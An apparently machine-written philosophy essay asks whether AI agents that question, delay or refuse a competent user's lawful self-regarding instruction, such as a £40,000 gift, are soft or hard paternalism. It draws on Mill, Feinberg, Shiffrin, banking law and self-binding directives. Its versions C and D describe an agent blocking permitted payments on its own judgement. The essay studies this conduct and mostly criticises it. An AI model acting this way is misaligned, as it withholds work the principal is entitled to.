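# AI checks on whether a user's values are stable: soft or hard paternalism?

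## What a value-stability check is, and two ways of classifying it

An AI agent is a program that not only answers a person's questions but also acts for them, such as by sending messages, booking travel or moving money between accounts. The person it acts for and takes instructions from is its principal, a term from agency law for the client of a broker or an attorney. The agent mostly does what the principal asks. Sometimes it has to stop first because the request may come from an impostor, has two possible meanings, or would harm someone else.

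In a value-stability check, an agent questions, delays or refuses a genuine and clear instruction that could harm only the principal, because the principal's values may have changed or may not last. The idea is likely to appeal to people who have watched a friend sign something away in a month of enthusiasm and regret it for years, but less so to people who dislike having to justify a change of heart to software.

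Critics can object that such a check is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, or taking it over, for that person's own good. Defenders can reply that it is only soft paternalism. Both claims are hard to assess as they stand, because philosophers and behavioural economists mean different things by "soft", and a check can be soft in one sense but not the other.

### One instruction, four versions of the check

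In an invented case, Mara is a competent adult whose AI agent can make payments from her accounts. Last year she told it that a house deposit was her top priority. Three weeks ago she joined a movement, and today she tells the agent to give the movement £40,000, most of her savings. The movement is lawful, and nobody else has a claim on the money.

The agent has two statements from the same person, a year apart, that do not fit together. It has no record of what happened in between. Mara may have thought about the movement for months before she joined. She may have gone off the idea of owning a house. Or someone may have spent last weekend pressing her for money. Her agent's designers could have built it to respond in any of four ways:

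- Version A: the agent asks her one question about the change and then complies.
- Version B: the agent holds the payment for 72 hours, but Mara has an override, a command that ends the hold and makes the agent pay at once.
- Version C: the agent holds the payment for 72 hours and there is no override. She has to wait.
- Version D: the agent refuses to pay until her answers about what matters to her match last year's. As long as she ranks the movement above the house, the money stays where it is.

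### The damaged bridge

Arguments about stopping people for their own good often go back to an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A person is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that the officer may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

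Mill allowed others to stop a person only when the danger is certain and nobody can warn him in time. If there is only a risk of harm, he thought, others should warn the person and then let him go ahead, because no one else can judge whether his motive is worth the risk. He made exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for people in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly.

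Mara's payment differs from the bridge case in two ways. Her agent has time to warn her, since a warning is one message. It also has no danger to report as definite as rotten planks, because nobody knows that the gift will turn out badly, and whether it does will depend partly on what she goes on caring about. Only the exception for excitement might still apply, and three weeks in a new movement might or might not produce that kind of state.

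Mill was writing against what he called paternal government. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a definition that also fits smaller cases in *Paternalism* (1971). He defined paternalism, roughly, as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values. His examples were mostly laws, such as those that require motorcyclists to wear helmets, ban swimming at public beaches when the lifeguards are off duty, or make people save for retirement. Because the definition includes values as well as welfare, an agent that holds up Mara's gift for the sake of what she said she valued is not exempt merely because the standard it applies was once hers.

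Dworkin also noted that the helmet law does not force on riders a good they reject. Most riders value their safety, but they value the pleasure of riding without a helmet more, or they underestimate the chance of a crash. Similarly, Mara may still want a house but want this more.

Dworkin later restated the definition as three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002): one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or promote the other's interests, values or good. The interference need not involve the law or the police. In one of his test cases, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and Dworkin leaves open whether she has limited her husband's liberty at all.

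### Soft and hard in Feinberg's sense

These definitions don't depend on the person's state when choosing, which was the main consideration for the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he concluded that the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person who engages in it on two grounds: the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or "temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not".

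Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, distinguished hard from soft paternalism. Under hard paternalism, the need to protect competent adults from the harmful results of their choices is a reason for restraint, even when those choices are fully voluntary. Soft paternalism does not count this as a reason. It permits restraint when a choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Feinberg thought that a choice made in ignorance, under threat or on drugs may be as foreign to a person as somebody else's choice, so stopping it does not thwart the person's will. Soft paternalism is therefore concerned with whether the choice is really the person's own, regardless of how wise it is.

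The encyclopedia entry separates the two positions with a variant of the bridge example, in which the man speaks only Japanese and the officer cannot make him understand. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he does know, and intends to drown himself, the soft paternalist must let him pass. A hard paternalist thinks the officer may, at least sometimes, keep holding him.

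All of this depends on voluntariness, which is a matter of degree. In *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) lists what affects it: how well informed people are, how well they reason about their options, how free they are from manipulation, outside pressure and inner compulsion, and how calm they are. The list does not include how long someone has held the values behind a choice, and whether it should is a separate question. A threshold has to separate choices that others must respect from choices they may stop, but it can vary from case to case. Grill's example is requiring more voluntariness from someone giving up his life than from someone giving blood. Feinberg cites a lawyer's remark that pressure the US Supreme Court considered too slight to invalidate a confession would clearly have been enough to invalidate a will.

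The soft position's allowance for temporary intervention is the part that matters for a value-stability check, because an agent that receives an instruction like Mara's usually cannot tell how voluntary it is. In Feinberg's example, B, who is drunk and badly informed, agrees to something dangerous that A proposes. Others may stop the deal for the night. In the morning B is sober, someone explains the risks, and B agrees again. The deal is as dangerous as before, but the soft paternalist no longer has a reason to block it, and anyone who still holds B back is doing so on hard paternalist grounds.

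Feinberg recognised two grounds for starting an inquiry of this kind. The first is a presumption, drawn from experience, that the person is not acting voluntarily. A bystander may grab the arm of a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe, because people hardly ever do that voluntarily. Feinberg thought that few kinds of conduct clearly support such a presumption. Suicide does not, in his view, since people kill themselves for too many different reasons. Stopping someone to inquire in that case must be justified by the second ground, which is that the harm is great and irreversible. In either case the presumption must be open to rebuttal, and the person under restraint should not have to rebut it. Feinberg wrote that it would be "a dubious compliment to Doe's autonomy" to make Doe, the man with the axe, prove that he is calm, competent and free.

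Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and an AI agent does not make laws. But he allowed that "a policeman (or anyone else)" may stop the man with the axe, so permission to intervene is not limited to the state.

Some think even this concedes too much. *Mill versus Paternalism* describes Feinberg's conclusion of 1971 as "a very severe hedging" of the absolute ban that Mill had intended. Feinberg called the stricter view hard anti-paternalism. Someone who holds it might refuse to interfere with a dangerous choice even to find out how voluntary it is. On that view, a value-stability check is objectionable regardless of its length or its questions.

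### Soft as a matter of cost

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "soft" and "hard" differently. With the economist Richard Thaler, he made the case for "nudges", changes in how options are presented that leave every option open. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, Sunstein (2013), writing about governments, proposed ranking paternalistic measures from hardest to softest by the cost they impose on the chooser. All costs count, including psychic ones, so a graphic warning that is upsetting enough can move some way towards the hard end. For readers who want a sharp line instead of a scale, he suggested calling a measure hard if it tries to improve people's welfare by imposing material costs on their choices, and soft if it influences those choices without imposing such costs.

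By this test, an advertising campaign for exercise is soft paternalism, and so is a rule that employers enrol their staff in a health plan unless the staff opt out. A criminal ban on marijuana and fuel-economy standards for cars are both hard paternalism, although Sunstein thinks the fuel-economy standards serve a goal drivers already have, which is to save money. The classification does not depend on how informed or sober the chooser was.

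His own two-by-two table crosses soft and hard with a second distinction, between correcting the means people choose and correcting their ends. This second distinction differs from Feinberg's, because people can pursue bizarre ends voluntarily or be forced to pursue sensible ones.

The same intervention can be soft in one sense and hard in the other. When the officer grabs a man who does not know the bridge is damaged, Feinberg would call it soft, because the man has not chosen to risk falling into the river. In Sunstein's sense it is very hard, because for the time being the man cannot cross at all. A graphic warning aimed at a smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway is soft for Sunstein, because the smoker can easily ignore it. But to the extent that it interferes with him, it interferes with a voluntary choice, which makes it hard in Feinberg's sense. Grill warns that "soft" is used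 in both ways and finds Sunstein's sense especially among economists.

Cost mattered to Mill too. He approved of labels on poison because he thought every buyer must want to know what is in the bottle. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He wrote of taxes meant to discourage drinking that "Every increase of cost is a prohibition" for those who cannot pay the new price. Grill likewise finds no clear line between imposing costs on a choice and preventing it. So cost, like voluntariness, comes in degrees, and it is not obvious how to measure it for someone in Mara's position.

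In a later essay, *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein uses a less confusing pair of terms for how much a measure burdens choice. He contrasts libertarian paternalists, who favour warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment, with coercive paternalists such as the philosopher Sarah Conly, who defend mandates and bans. From here on, this report uses "soft" and "hard" only in Feinberg's sense. It calls a measure "libertarian" if it steers people for their own good while leaving every option open with little burden, and "coercive" if it removes an option or makes it burdensome for the same reason. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories, which the table illustrates with examples from outside the Mara case.

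| | Cheap to resist (libertarian) | Costly to resist (coercive) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice not voluntary, or voluntariness in doubt (soft) | A warning to a walker who may not know that the bridge is unsafe | Seizing a walker whom nobody can warn in time |
| Choice sufficiently voluntary (hard) | A graphic warning aimed at a smoker who already knows the risk | A heavy fine for a motorcyclist who understands the danger and rides without a helmet |

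A check's row depends on how the person came to choose and whether the restraint is there to establish that, while its column depends on what it would take for the person to go ahead regardless. Knowing one therefore reveals little about the other. For example, versions B and C of Mara's check both last 72 hours, and a designer could give the same reason for both, but Mara can end B with a command and has to sit out C. The override makes B easier to resist, but it doesn't show whether her wish to give the money away is voluntary.

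A check can also change from soft to hard paternalism while it is running. Suppose an agent imposes a delay to find out whether an instruction is voluntary, and learns on the first evening that it clearly is. The agent then has every reason to treat the choice as the person's own, so any further delay is hard paternalism, as it was with B on the morning after, even though nobody has changed a setting.

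Two developers could therefore both call their product soft and mean different things. One might point to the override button, which is evidence about the column. The other might say that the delay exists only to make sure the user means it, which is a claim about the row and doesn't specify what happens once the user has said yes.

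## Is the check paternalistic at all?

Soft and hard are both kinds of paternalism, so neither word applies to a check that is not paternalistic, and many checks are not. An agent may stop before a payment for several reasons unrelated to the customer's own good. These can all look the same to the customer, because in each case a message appears and the money is not sent.

### What the check is for

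Mara's agent might stop because she has not said whether the £40,000 should go to the movement's charity or its bookshop. It might ask for a code from her phone to make sure that nobody else is using her password. It might also stop because half of the money turns out to belong to her brother, or because the payment might make the agent's developer a party to money laundering.

We can separate these checks from paternalistic ones by asking whether each would still be needed if the payment could not leave Mara worse off. The agent would still need to know whether to pay the charity or the bookshop. It would still need the code, because an impostor has no authority over Mara's savings, even to move them to an account with better interest. Her brother would still own his half, and money laundering would still be a crime. But nobody would have a reason to build a value-stability check if a change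 in Mara's values could not harm her.

If a developer fears complaints, the question should be whether it would keep the check if it did not care how Mara fared. A developer worried about lawsuits would keep it. Asking whether it would keep the check if the payment could not hurt Mara is misleading, because she would then have nothing to complain about and the developer would drop the check, even though it only ever cared about itself.

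Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, makes a similar allowance. Fatima's doctors have told her that loud concerts are ruining her hearing. Her friend Rob, who is worried about her hearing, hides the keys to his car, which is her only way to get to tonight's concert. Groll notes that this may not be paternalism, or not straightforwardly, if Rob mainly wants no part in her harming herself, though many people would call it that. Calling a self-protective check soft or hard paternalism would likewise misdescribe it, though the check can still be a nuisance or an injustice.

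The relevant purpose behind a check is the developer's, and developers may not think they are overriding anybody. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without intending to or noticing. A developer could therefore build a paternalistic check while sincerely describing it as a safety feature. The check's design, especially what ends it, is often better evidence of its purpose than the developer's description. If Mara can end the check with a code from her phone, it is about her identity, but if she has to give the right answer about her priorities, it is about those priorities.

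Many real checks will have more than one purpose. Dworkin counts an act as paternalistic only if the person's own good is the sole reason for it, but he also asked what to say when a legislature passes a rule for paternalistic reasons although other reasons would have been enough to justify it. For a developer, the answer depends on whether it would have acted on the other reason, not just on whether it can cite one afterwards. Groll asks whether someone acts "only (or overridingly)" for another person's good, which is looser than Dworkin's wording and probably fits software better.

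It also helps to apply the test to each part of a check separately. Suppose the 72-hour hold in version C gives a fraud team two hours to look into the recipient, and gives Mara the other seventy to think. The fraud check justifies only those two hours, so without the concern for Mara, C would be a two-hour hold.

Version D could also have a security purpose, because a sudden change in what a customer says she cares about might mean that someone else has taken over her account. But D would refuse to pay even if Mara proved who she is with a passport and a video call.

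The question in version A might have nothing to do with her own good. If the agent has been moving £500 a month into a deposit account because of what she said last year, today's order is clear but leaves the agent unsure whether to continue those transfers. Asking her is routine, and she can answer after the £40,000 payment. If the agent holds the payment until she replies, the developer needs some other reason for the hold.

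### Refusing to help

Even if the check is meant for Mara's own good, a developer can deny that it is paternalistic, on the grounds that the agent has only declined to help her and has not interfered with her. She can still open her banking app and make the transfer herself, as she could before she had an agent.

This is a serious defence if paternalism is defined in terms of liberty. Dworkin doubts that every unwelcome act done for someone's good interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy. In one of his examples, a father distrusts one child's judgement about money, so he leaves that child's inheritance to a sibling to spend in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so Dworkin sees no interference with liberty, or with autonomy on most conceptions of it. Groll thinks Feinberg would probably take the same view of Rob, who was free to hide the keys because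 they were his. This position is appealing because it lets people decline to help one another without defending their motives.

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a wider account in 2000. In the definition that Groll quotes from her, A behaves paternalistically towards B, by acting or by failing to act, when four things are true:

- A aims to affect B or B's "sphere of legitimate agency", or to avoid such an effect.
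- A's judgement or agency takes the place of B's.
- The matter concerns B's own interests or is legitimately under B's control.
- A does this because she regards her own judgement or agency on the matter as better than B's in some respect.

An act can be paternalistic without restricting anyone's liberty. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, reports Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help another person put up shelves. The refusal is not paternalistic if the reason is that helping would be inconvenient, but it is if the reason is that learning carpentry would be good for the other person, who won't learn without a push. It is paternalistic in that case even though it stops nobody from building shelves.

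Cholbi argues for treating omissions this way. A paternalist works out what the other person will do if she acts and what he will do if she doesn't, then picks whichever leads to the result she thinks better for him. In both cases she is trying to regulate his choice because she thinks her own judgement is superior, so Cholbi finds no basis for a moral distinction between the act and the omission.

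The philosopher Jonathan Quong objected that Shiffrin's definition misclassifies some refusals, such as refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. Quong argues that because the £50 is his own, the matter is under his control, so Shiffrin's definition cannot count the refusal as paternalistic. Begon replies that the refusal is aimed at what the borrower does to his own body, which is under the borrower's control. This reply seems right, and it also applies to an agent that holds up Mara's gift, because the gift is hers even if the software belongs to the developer.

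Begon accepts that Shiffrin never explains how to tell what belongs to whom, and that few people share her intuitions about some other cases. In one, a park ranger stops a climber because an accident would devastate the climber's spouse. Shiffrin would call that paternalism even though the ranger is not acting for the climber's good. On her account, then, a check can be paternalistic even if it fails the purpose test, as when an agent holds up Mara's gift to spare her mother a shock. Under most other definitions, this would not be paternalism, and those definitions seem closer to what people ordinarily mean by the word.

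Version D meets all four of Shiffrin's conditions, even if its designers say they are applying Mara's own ranking from last year rather than their own judgement. Shiffrin thinks it is paternalistic even to hide the cigarettes of someone who agrees that she wants to stop smoking. The person who hides them shares the smoker's goal but distrusts her ability to pursue it. D's designers have a weaker defence, because Mara may no longer have the goal and they have decided which of her two rankings should count.

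Version C is also paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, though less obviously. The agent takes no view of the movement and pays after three days whatever Mara has concluded, so its designers could say that they trust her judgement completely and only want the one she reaches by Friday rather than the one she made on Tuesday. But it is also up to Mara to decide when she has thought about a gift for long enough, and the designers have decided that for her. This is a smaller decision than the one D takes over.

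If Mara can easily pay in some other way, then, neither version is paternalistic on a liberty-based definition, but both are on Shiffrin's. Shiffrin's definition seems to capture better what people resent about being refused "for your own good", since they often mind the reason more than the inconvenience. Still, paternalism that leaves Mara able to pay in two minutes interferes far less than holding someone back from a bridge. Groll thinks Rob wrongs Fatima to some degree, because competent adults have a right that others not act only or overridingly for their good without authorisation, but he does not think this right always outweighs everything else.

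### When the agent has agreed to act

Rob never promised Fatima a car, but Mara's agent exists partly to make payments for her. A court has considered what someone in a similar position may question.

In 2018, fraudsters posing as investigators persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were in danger. She told Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, in two payments. A police officer had already warned the couple about the fraud, and the bank phoned Mrs Philipp before each payment to check that she wanted to go ahead, which she confirmed both times. She later sued the bank, arguing that it should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

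The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that claim in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. Lord Leggatt (2023), giving the court's judgment, held that a bank making a payment acts as its customer's agent and has a strict duty to carry out an authorised instruction promptly. The "wisdom or risks" of the payment are not the bank's concern unless the contract says otherwise.

The judgment also sets out what a bank may, or sometimes must, question:

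- The instruction may be unclear. In a case from 1926, a customer's telegram told his bank to stop a cheque and gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked him what he meant. The House of Lords did not doubt that such a duty exists, although it found that the bank had not breached it.
- Someone else may have given the instruction on the customer's behalf. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that this person is defrauding the customer, it must find out whether the customer really authorised the payment.
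- The bank may have reasonable grounds to believe that the customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money.
- The payment may be unlawful, in which case the bank does not have to make it.

Leggatt also left open the possibility that a bank should pause when it has important information that its customer lacks, such as a reliable tip from the police. He took the idea from an Australian judge, whose example was a carrier told to leave goods on a loading platform that turns out to be about to burn. The idea did not help Mrs Philipp, because when she gave the instructions she already knew that the sums were large, the accounts were abroad and the payees were new to her.

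Most of these grounds would still apply if the customer's good were not at stake. The exceptions are incapacity and a fact the customer doesn't know, which are roughly the banking versions of Mill's delirious man and his damaged bridge. Neither seems to apply to Mara. Nothing suggests that she lacks capacity, and the main fact her agent can offer is something she said a year ago. If the agent owed her the same duty as a bank, it would have to make the payment, and versions C and D would breach that duty unless its terms of service allowed them.

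Barclays's contract with Mrs Philipp had such a term, which let the bank refuse payments that it reasonably thought were connected to fraud. The bank could rely on that clause when it blocked a third transfer, of £250,000, after the police contacted it. Leggatt remarked that without the clause, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue if the refusal had cost her money.

The judgment concerns current accounts, and what an AI agent owes its user will depend on its own contract and the law that governs it. The judgment also does not settle whether stopping Mrs Philipp would have been soft or hard paternalism. Her lawyers argued that she had not really intended to pay criminals, and Leggatt answered that an intention based on a mistake is still a real intention. But Feinberg counted mistakes among the things that make a choice less voluntary, so a soft paternalist could have favoured stopping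 a payment that the bank had a duty to make.

An agreement to act weakens the defence that the agent has merely declined to help. A friend who won't lend his car withholds a favour, but an agent that agrees to make payments and then doesn't make one fails to do something Mara was entitled to expect. She may have made plans assuming the money would arrive. Holding the payment without telling her is worse, because she then has no reason to open her banking app. Dworkin lists withholding information that a person has a right to among the clear cases of interference.

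The defence also fails if Mara has no other practical way to pay, for example because only the agent can log in to the account, or because she is recovering from eye surgery and cannot use the app. The lack of an alternative is not enough by itself, since Rob's car was Fatima's only way to the concert and it was still his car. But the £40,000 belongs to Mara, so an agent that controls the only access to it is keeping her from her own property, as Rob would be if he had hidden the keys to Fatima's car. Groll discusses that case too, and thinks Rob violates her property rights. So even on a liberty-based definition, C would then interfere with Mara for three days, and D would do so for as long as she kept giving the wrong answer.

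### When the agent only asks

Version A only asks Mara a question before it pays, and on the traditional view a question cannot be paternalistic. Cholbi points out that Mill ruled out compulsion but allowed people to reason with, persuade and even entreat others. Dworkin says that giving people information and good arguments is normally the opposite of paternalism. According to Begon, Shiffrin also thinks that reasoned persuasion shows proper respect for a person's agency. Galley, in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further and argues that people have a prima facie duty not to let distrust stop them from trying to persuade others, because giving people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If that holds for Mara's gift, saying nothing on the assumption that she is past listening would be less respectful than asking.

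Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, disagrees, arguing that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of that person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in a matter that is the person's own. In Begon's account of the argument, one problem is offering reasons too early, before the person has had a chance to work things out alone. For example, a relative might start listing the drawbacks of a job before you have finished describing it, which is annoying even if every drawback is real.

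*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion is not always respectful, but argues that it is wrong in those cases because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, which roughly means that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs.

The gift is Mara's own affair, so A meets one of Tsai's conditions. Whether it meets the others depends on why the developer included the question and how the agent words it. "Last year you said the house deposit came first. Has that changed?" conveys little distrust, and it comes after she has given the order, so it doesn't cut her thinking short. Asking instead "Are you sure you have thought about what these people want from you?" implies that she hasn't. A developer who chose that wording believing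 that new members of movements can't be trusted with money would probably have built a paternalistic check by Tsai's standard.

If paternalism is wrong because it goes against Mara's will, whether she minds the question matters more than how it is worded. She might welcome the blunter question if she enjoys an argument, and she might reasonably object even to the polite one if she has told the agent to stop bringing up the house.

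Under Shiffrin's definition, A is harder to fault, because the agent pays no matter what Mara replies and nobody's judgement replaces hers. But if the agent keeps the money until she gives a reason that it classes as satisfactory, her answer becomes a condition of payment, and A starts to work like D. Asking again after she has answered is a milder version of the same problem, since it mainly implies that her first answer was not good enough.

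## Consent given before or after the check

In all four versions, Mara's agent checks her without first asking whether she wants it to. Suppose instead that last year, after a cousin gave his savings to a guru and spent months trying to get them back, she told the agent, "If I ever ask you to give away more than £10,000, wait 72 hours before you pay." Today she tells the agent to make the £40,000 gift, and it waits. This looks the same as version C, and Mara may be just as annoyed, but the agent is following an instruction she gave it herself.

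Mara's instruction is an advance authorisation, that is, specific consent given beforehand to a later check. On Dworkin's definition, interference is paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it, so a check she has validly authorised is not paternalistic. It is less clear whether this still holds if she changes her mind about the authorisation too.

### Tying one's own hands

Cholbi argues that consent has this effect because a paternalist puts her own judgement in place of someone else's, whereas a hold that Mara has agreed to follows Mara's own judgement. For him, the consent need only be "minimally rational", and it counts even if the person acting on it privately thinks he knows better. It can even cover force, as when psychiatric patients sign Ulysses contracts, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. But consent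 answers only the charge of paternalism, and Cholbi notes that the same conduct may still be manipulative or deceptive.

Cholbi's account also shows how serious the charge would be without consent. He divides practical reasoning into three powers: recognising that an end is worth considering, choosing among such ends, and carrying out the choice. In his example, a recovered alcoholic wants her adult son not to drink. She could hide the existence of alcohol from him as far as possible, lie to him about its dangers, or, if he has already decided to abstain, conceal an invitation from a hard-drinking friend. All three involve deception, but Cholbi finds the last least objectionable because the mother accepts her son's decision and doubts only that he can stick to it. If Mara no longer puts the house first, a hold placed for its sake without her asking is more serious, because it interferes with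 her choice among ends.

Feinberg reaches a similar view of consent for different reasons. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson reports that Feinberg regards adults as sovereign over their own lives, and that this sovereignty includes the power to take on commitments and give up rights, even far into the future. A voluntary past choice may therefore rightfully "fetter" a present one. Arneson is setting out what Feinberg's position implies here, though he himself rejects Feinberg's ban on hard paternalism.

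Not every past choice binds in this way. When Mara said last year that the deposit was her top priority, she didn't commit herself to anything, because people often state priorities without meaning to limit what they may do later. Version D's designers therefore can't cite her old ranking as consent to D.

### When the principal tells the agent to drop it

On the first evening of the hold, Mara writes to the agent: "Forget what I said last year. Pay them now." Her authorisation covered exactly this situation, but she is a competent adult and it is her money.

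Parfit (1984) described a case like this in *Reasons and Persons*, and Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reprints the start of it. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he begs. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist".

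Suppose that in middle age he does ask her to revoke it. One answer is that she should keep her promise to the young man. He wanted the promise because he foresaw this request, so the request alone can't be a reason to break it. And if she takes his words literally, the only person who could release her no longer exists. Parfit's theory of identity partly supports this answer. He argues that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which can hold to different degrees, and not the continued existence of a particular body. A man who has lost the convictions that shaped his youth is less connected to his younger self than he was the year after he signed.

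The other answer is that she should do what her husband now asks. Legally, and to everyone who knows him, he is the man she made the promise to, and people can normally release others from promises made to them. He will also have to live with the result, and he may have learned something, for example that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year.

The young man's claim that he will cease to exist doesn't really help him. If he is right, he was giving away another man's estates, and sovereignty in Feinberg's sense covers only one's own life. If he is wrong, he can still release his wife from her promise. The better argument for refusing treats him as one person throughout, who had a right to limit his own later choices and used it.

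Readers who admire the young man's plan may want his wife to refuse. Mara's case is the reverse, because her earlier self was cautious and her present self has the ideals. Always following the earlier instruction would protect his gift and block hers. Anyone who wants only one of these results is probably judging the gifts, which neither the wife nor the agent was asked to do.

Mara's authorisation is easier to defend than the nobleman's because it binds her for only three days. After that she decides, whatever she thought last year. Holding her to it is like holding someone to a notice period. Version D could also have an authorisation, such as "Don't pay until I put the house first again." But if Mara had changed her mind for good, she could never get out of it, and the agent would be in the position of the nobleman's wife for the rest of Mara's life. Arneson qualifies Feinberg's principle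 with the words "within limits", and a lifelong veto over Mara's use of her own savings plausibly falls outside them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem for AI assistants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. They think it may be unclear whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her present autonomy. Part of the difficulty is that Alice never said how long the arrangement should last or how she could end it.

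### People who expect to change their minds

Psychiatry has a practical version of this arrangement, called a self-binding directive. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a document in which a person consents in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis.

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK surveyed its mailing list on whether it is a good idea for people to state that they want their care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness. Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed the answers in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). Of 932 respondents who reported a clinical diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought it was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% disagreed. Respondents also gave 565 usable written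 explanations. Of the 463 people who wrote in favour, 411 (89%) gave distorted thinking when unwell as a reason. One had given mental health staff permission to detain her or him if necessary, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

These figures need some caution because only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, a figure that includes carers. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. But many respondents knew what they were endorsing. Among those who gave written reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained involuntarily. Detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%).

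The results apply only partly to Mara. Most respondents, whether for or against, seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only once illness had impaired their capacity to decide about treatment. Gergel and colleagues contrast this with proposals to apply directives regardless of capacity, or because they express a person's long-term values. The survey therefore gives little support to checking a competent person whose values have changed.

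Bipolar episodes also tend to end and recur, so someone who signs a directive has often been through one and can look back on the next after recovering. Mara has never joined a movement before and may never leave this one, so she may never return to her old values and be able to say which instruction she really meant. Even with illness, people disagree about which state's wishes should count. Of the 65 people who rejected directives in writing, 26 said that their thinking when unwell could be valid, and one described manic periods as happy and productive.

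The respondents' practical worries apply better to AI checks. One opponent wrote that "I may have changed my mind about things and not updated the original plan". Others asked whether someone writing a directive would be well enough and have the right information, or might be under pressure from relatives or from someone after money. The same problems could arise when a healthy person gives instructions to software.

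### What makes an authorisation valid

A valid authorisation has to be specific, because Cholbi's argument concerns consent to a particular kind of treatment. Mara's instruction specifies a kind of payment, an amount and a length of time. An instruction such as "Stop me if I seem different" would leave the agent to decide what counts as different, and the developer would again be making much of that judgement.

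Consent also has to be informed. Before Mara agrees, the agent should tell her that it will hold the money even if she insists, is certain, or needs to pay urgently. People picturing a future hold may imagine being grateful for it, but they should also imagine standing in a solicitor's office while the hold delays their payment.

The authorisation must be voluntary by the same standard as the choices it will restrain. If three weeks of enthusiasm for a movement raises doubts about a gift, then a burst of enthusiasm for self-discipline on New Year's Day should raise doubts about an authorisation, and so should a partner standing behind Mara while she types it.

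Finally, the authorisation should specify how she can revoke it. If she can cancel it immediately, she can end any hold, so she has in effect chosen version B. For the hold to work like version C, cancellation has to take at least 72 hours. She could also require another person's agreement, as the nobleman did, or have the authorisation expire after a year so that it doesn't outlast her reasons for it. If the authorisation doesn't cover revocation, the agent should follow her present instruction. She could have explicitly given up the power to revoke it but didn't, and a developer shouldn't claim more control over her than she clearly gave.

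General terms of service do not meet these conditions. Suppose Mara once clicked "accept" on a long document that included a right to "delay transactions where appropriate for your protection". The Barclays case showed that a clause can affect whether an agent may legally refuse a payment. But this one doesn't mention gifts, a change of values or 72 hours, and Mara may never have read it. If the agent handles all her payments, she may have had little choice but to accept, and closing her account may be the only way to revoke her consent.

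A developer could reply that accepting the terms was minimally rational, since Mara wanted the service and the terms came with it. But this shows only that she rationally agreed to use the service, not that she made any judgement about being stopped when her priorities change. Without that judgement, the agent isn't carrying out a decision of hers when it stops her.

### Approval after the event

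Suppose Mara authorised nothing, but the agent holds the payment anyway, and on the third day she cancels the gift and thanks the agent. Her thanks might seem to make up for the missing consent.

Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value, give this kind of approval a large role. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a requirement of "reflective endorsement". They measure how dissatisfied a person would be with their whole interaction with an AI system up to some end point, judging by the preferences held at that point. The system's way of acting is admissible only if this dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance. They propose this because people may later regret what satisfied them at the time, and come to approve of what felt burdensome.

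Arneson's account of Feinberg supports the opposite view. Young adults might take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist has no grounds for a ban, even if most of them would later be glad of it. Similarly, a loan contract does not become void just because the borrower later thinks it unwise. Voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice when the person makes it. On this view, people have authority over their own futures but cannot authorise something that has already happened to them.

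The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are answers to different questions. Kanwal and Tran ask whether an interaction went well for the person, while Arneson asks whether an interference overrode a voluntary choice, which it may have done even if everything turned out well. Mara can be glad that she still has £40,000 and also think that the agent had no right to hold it.

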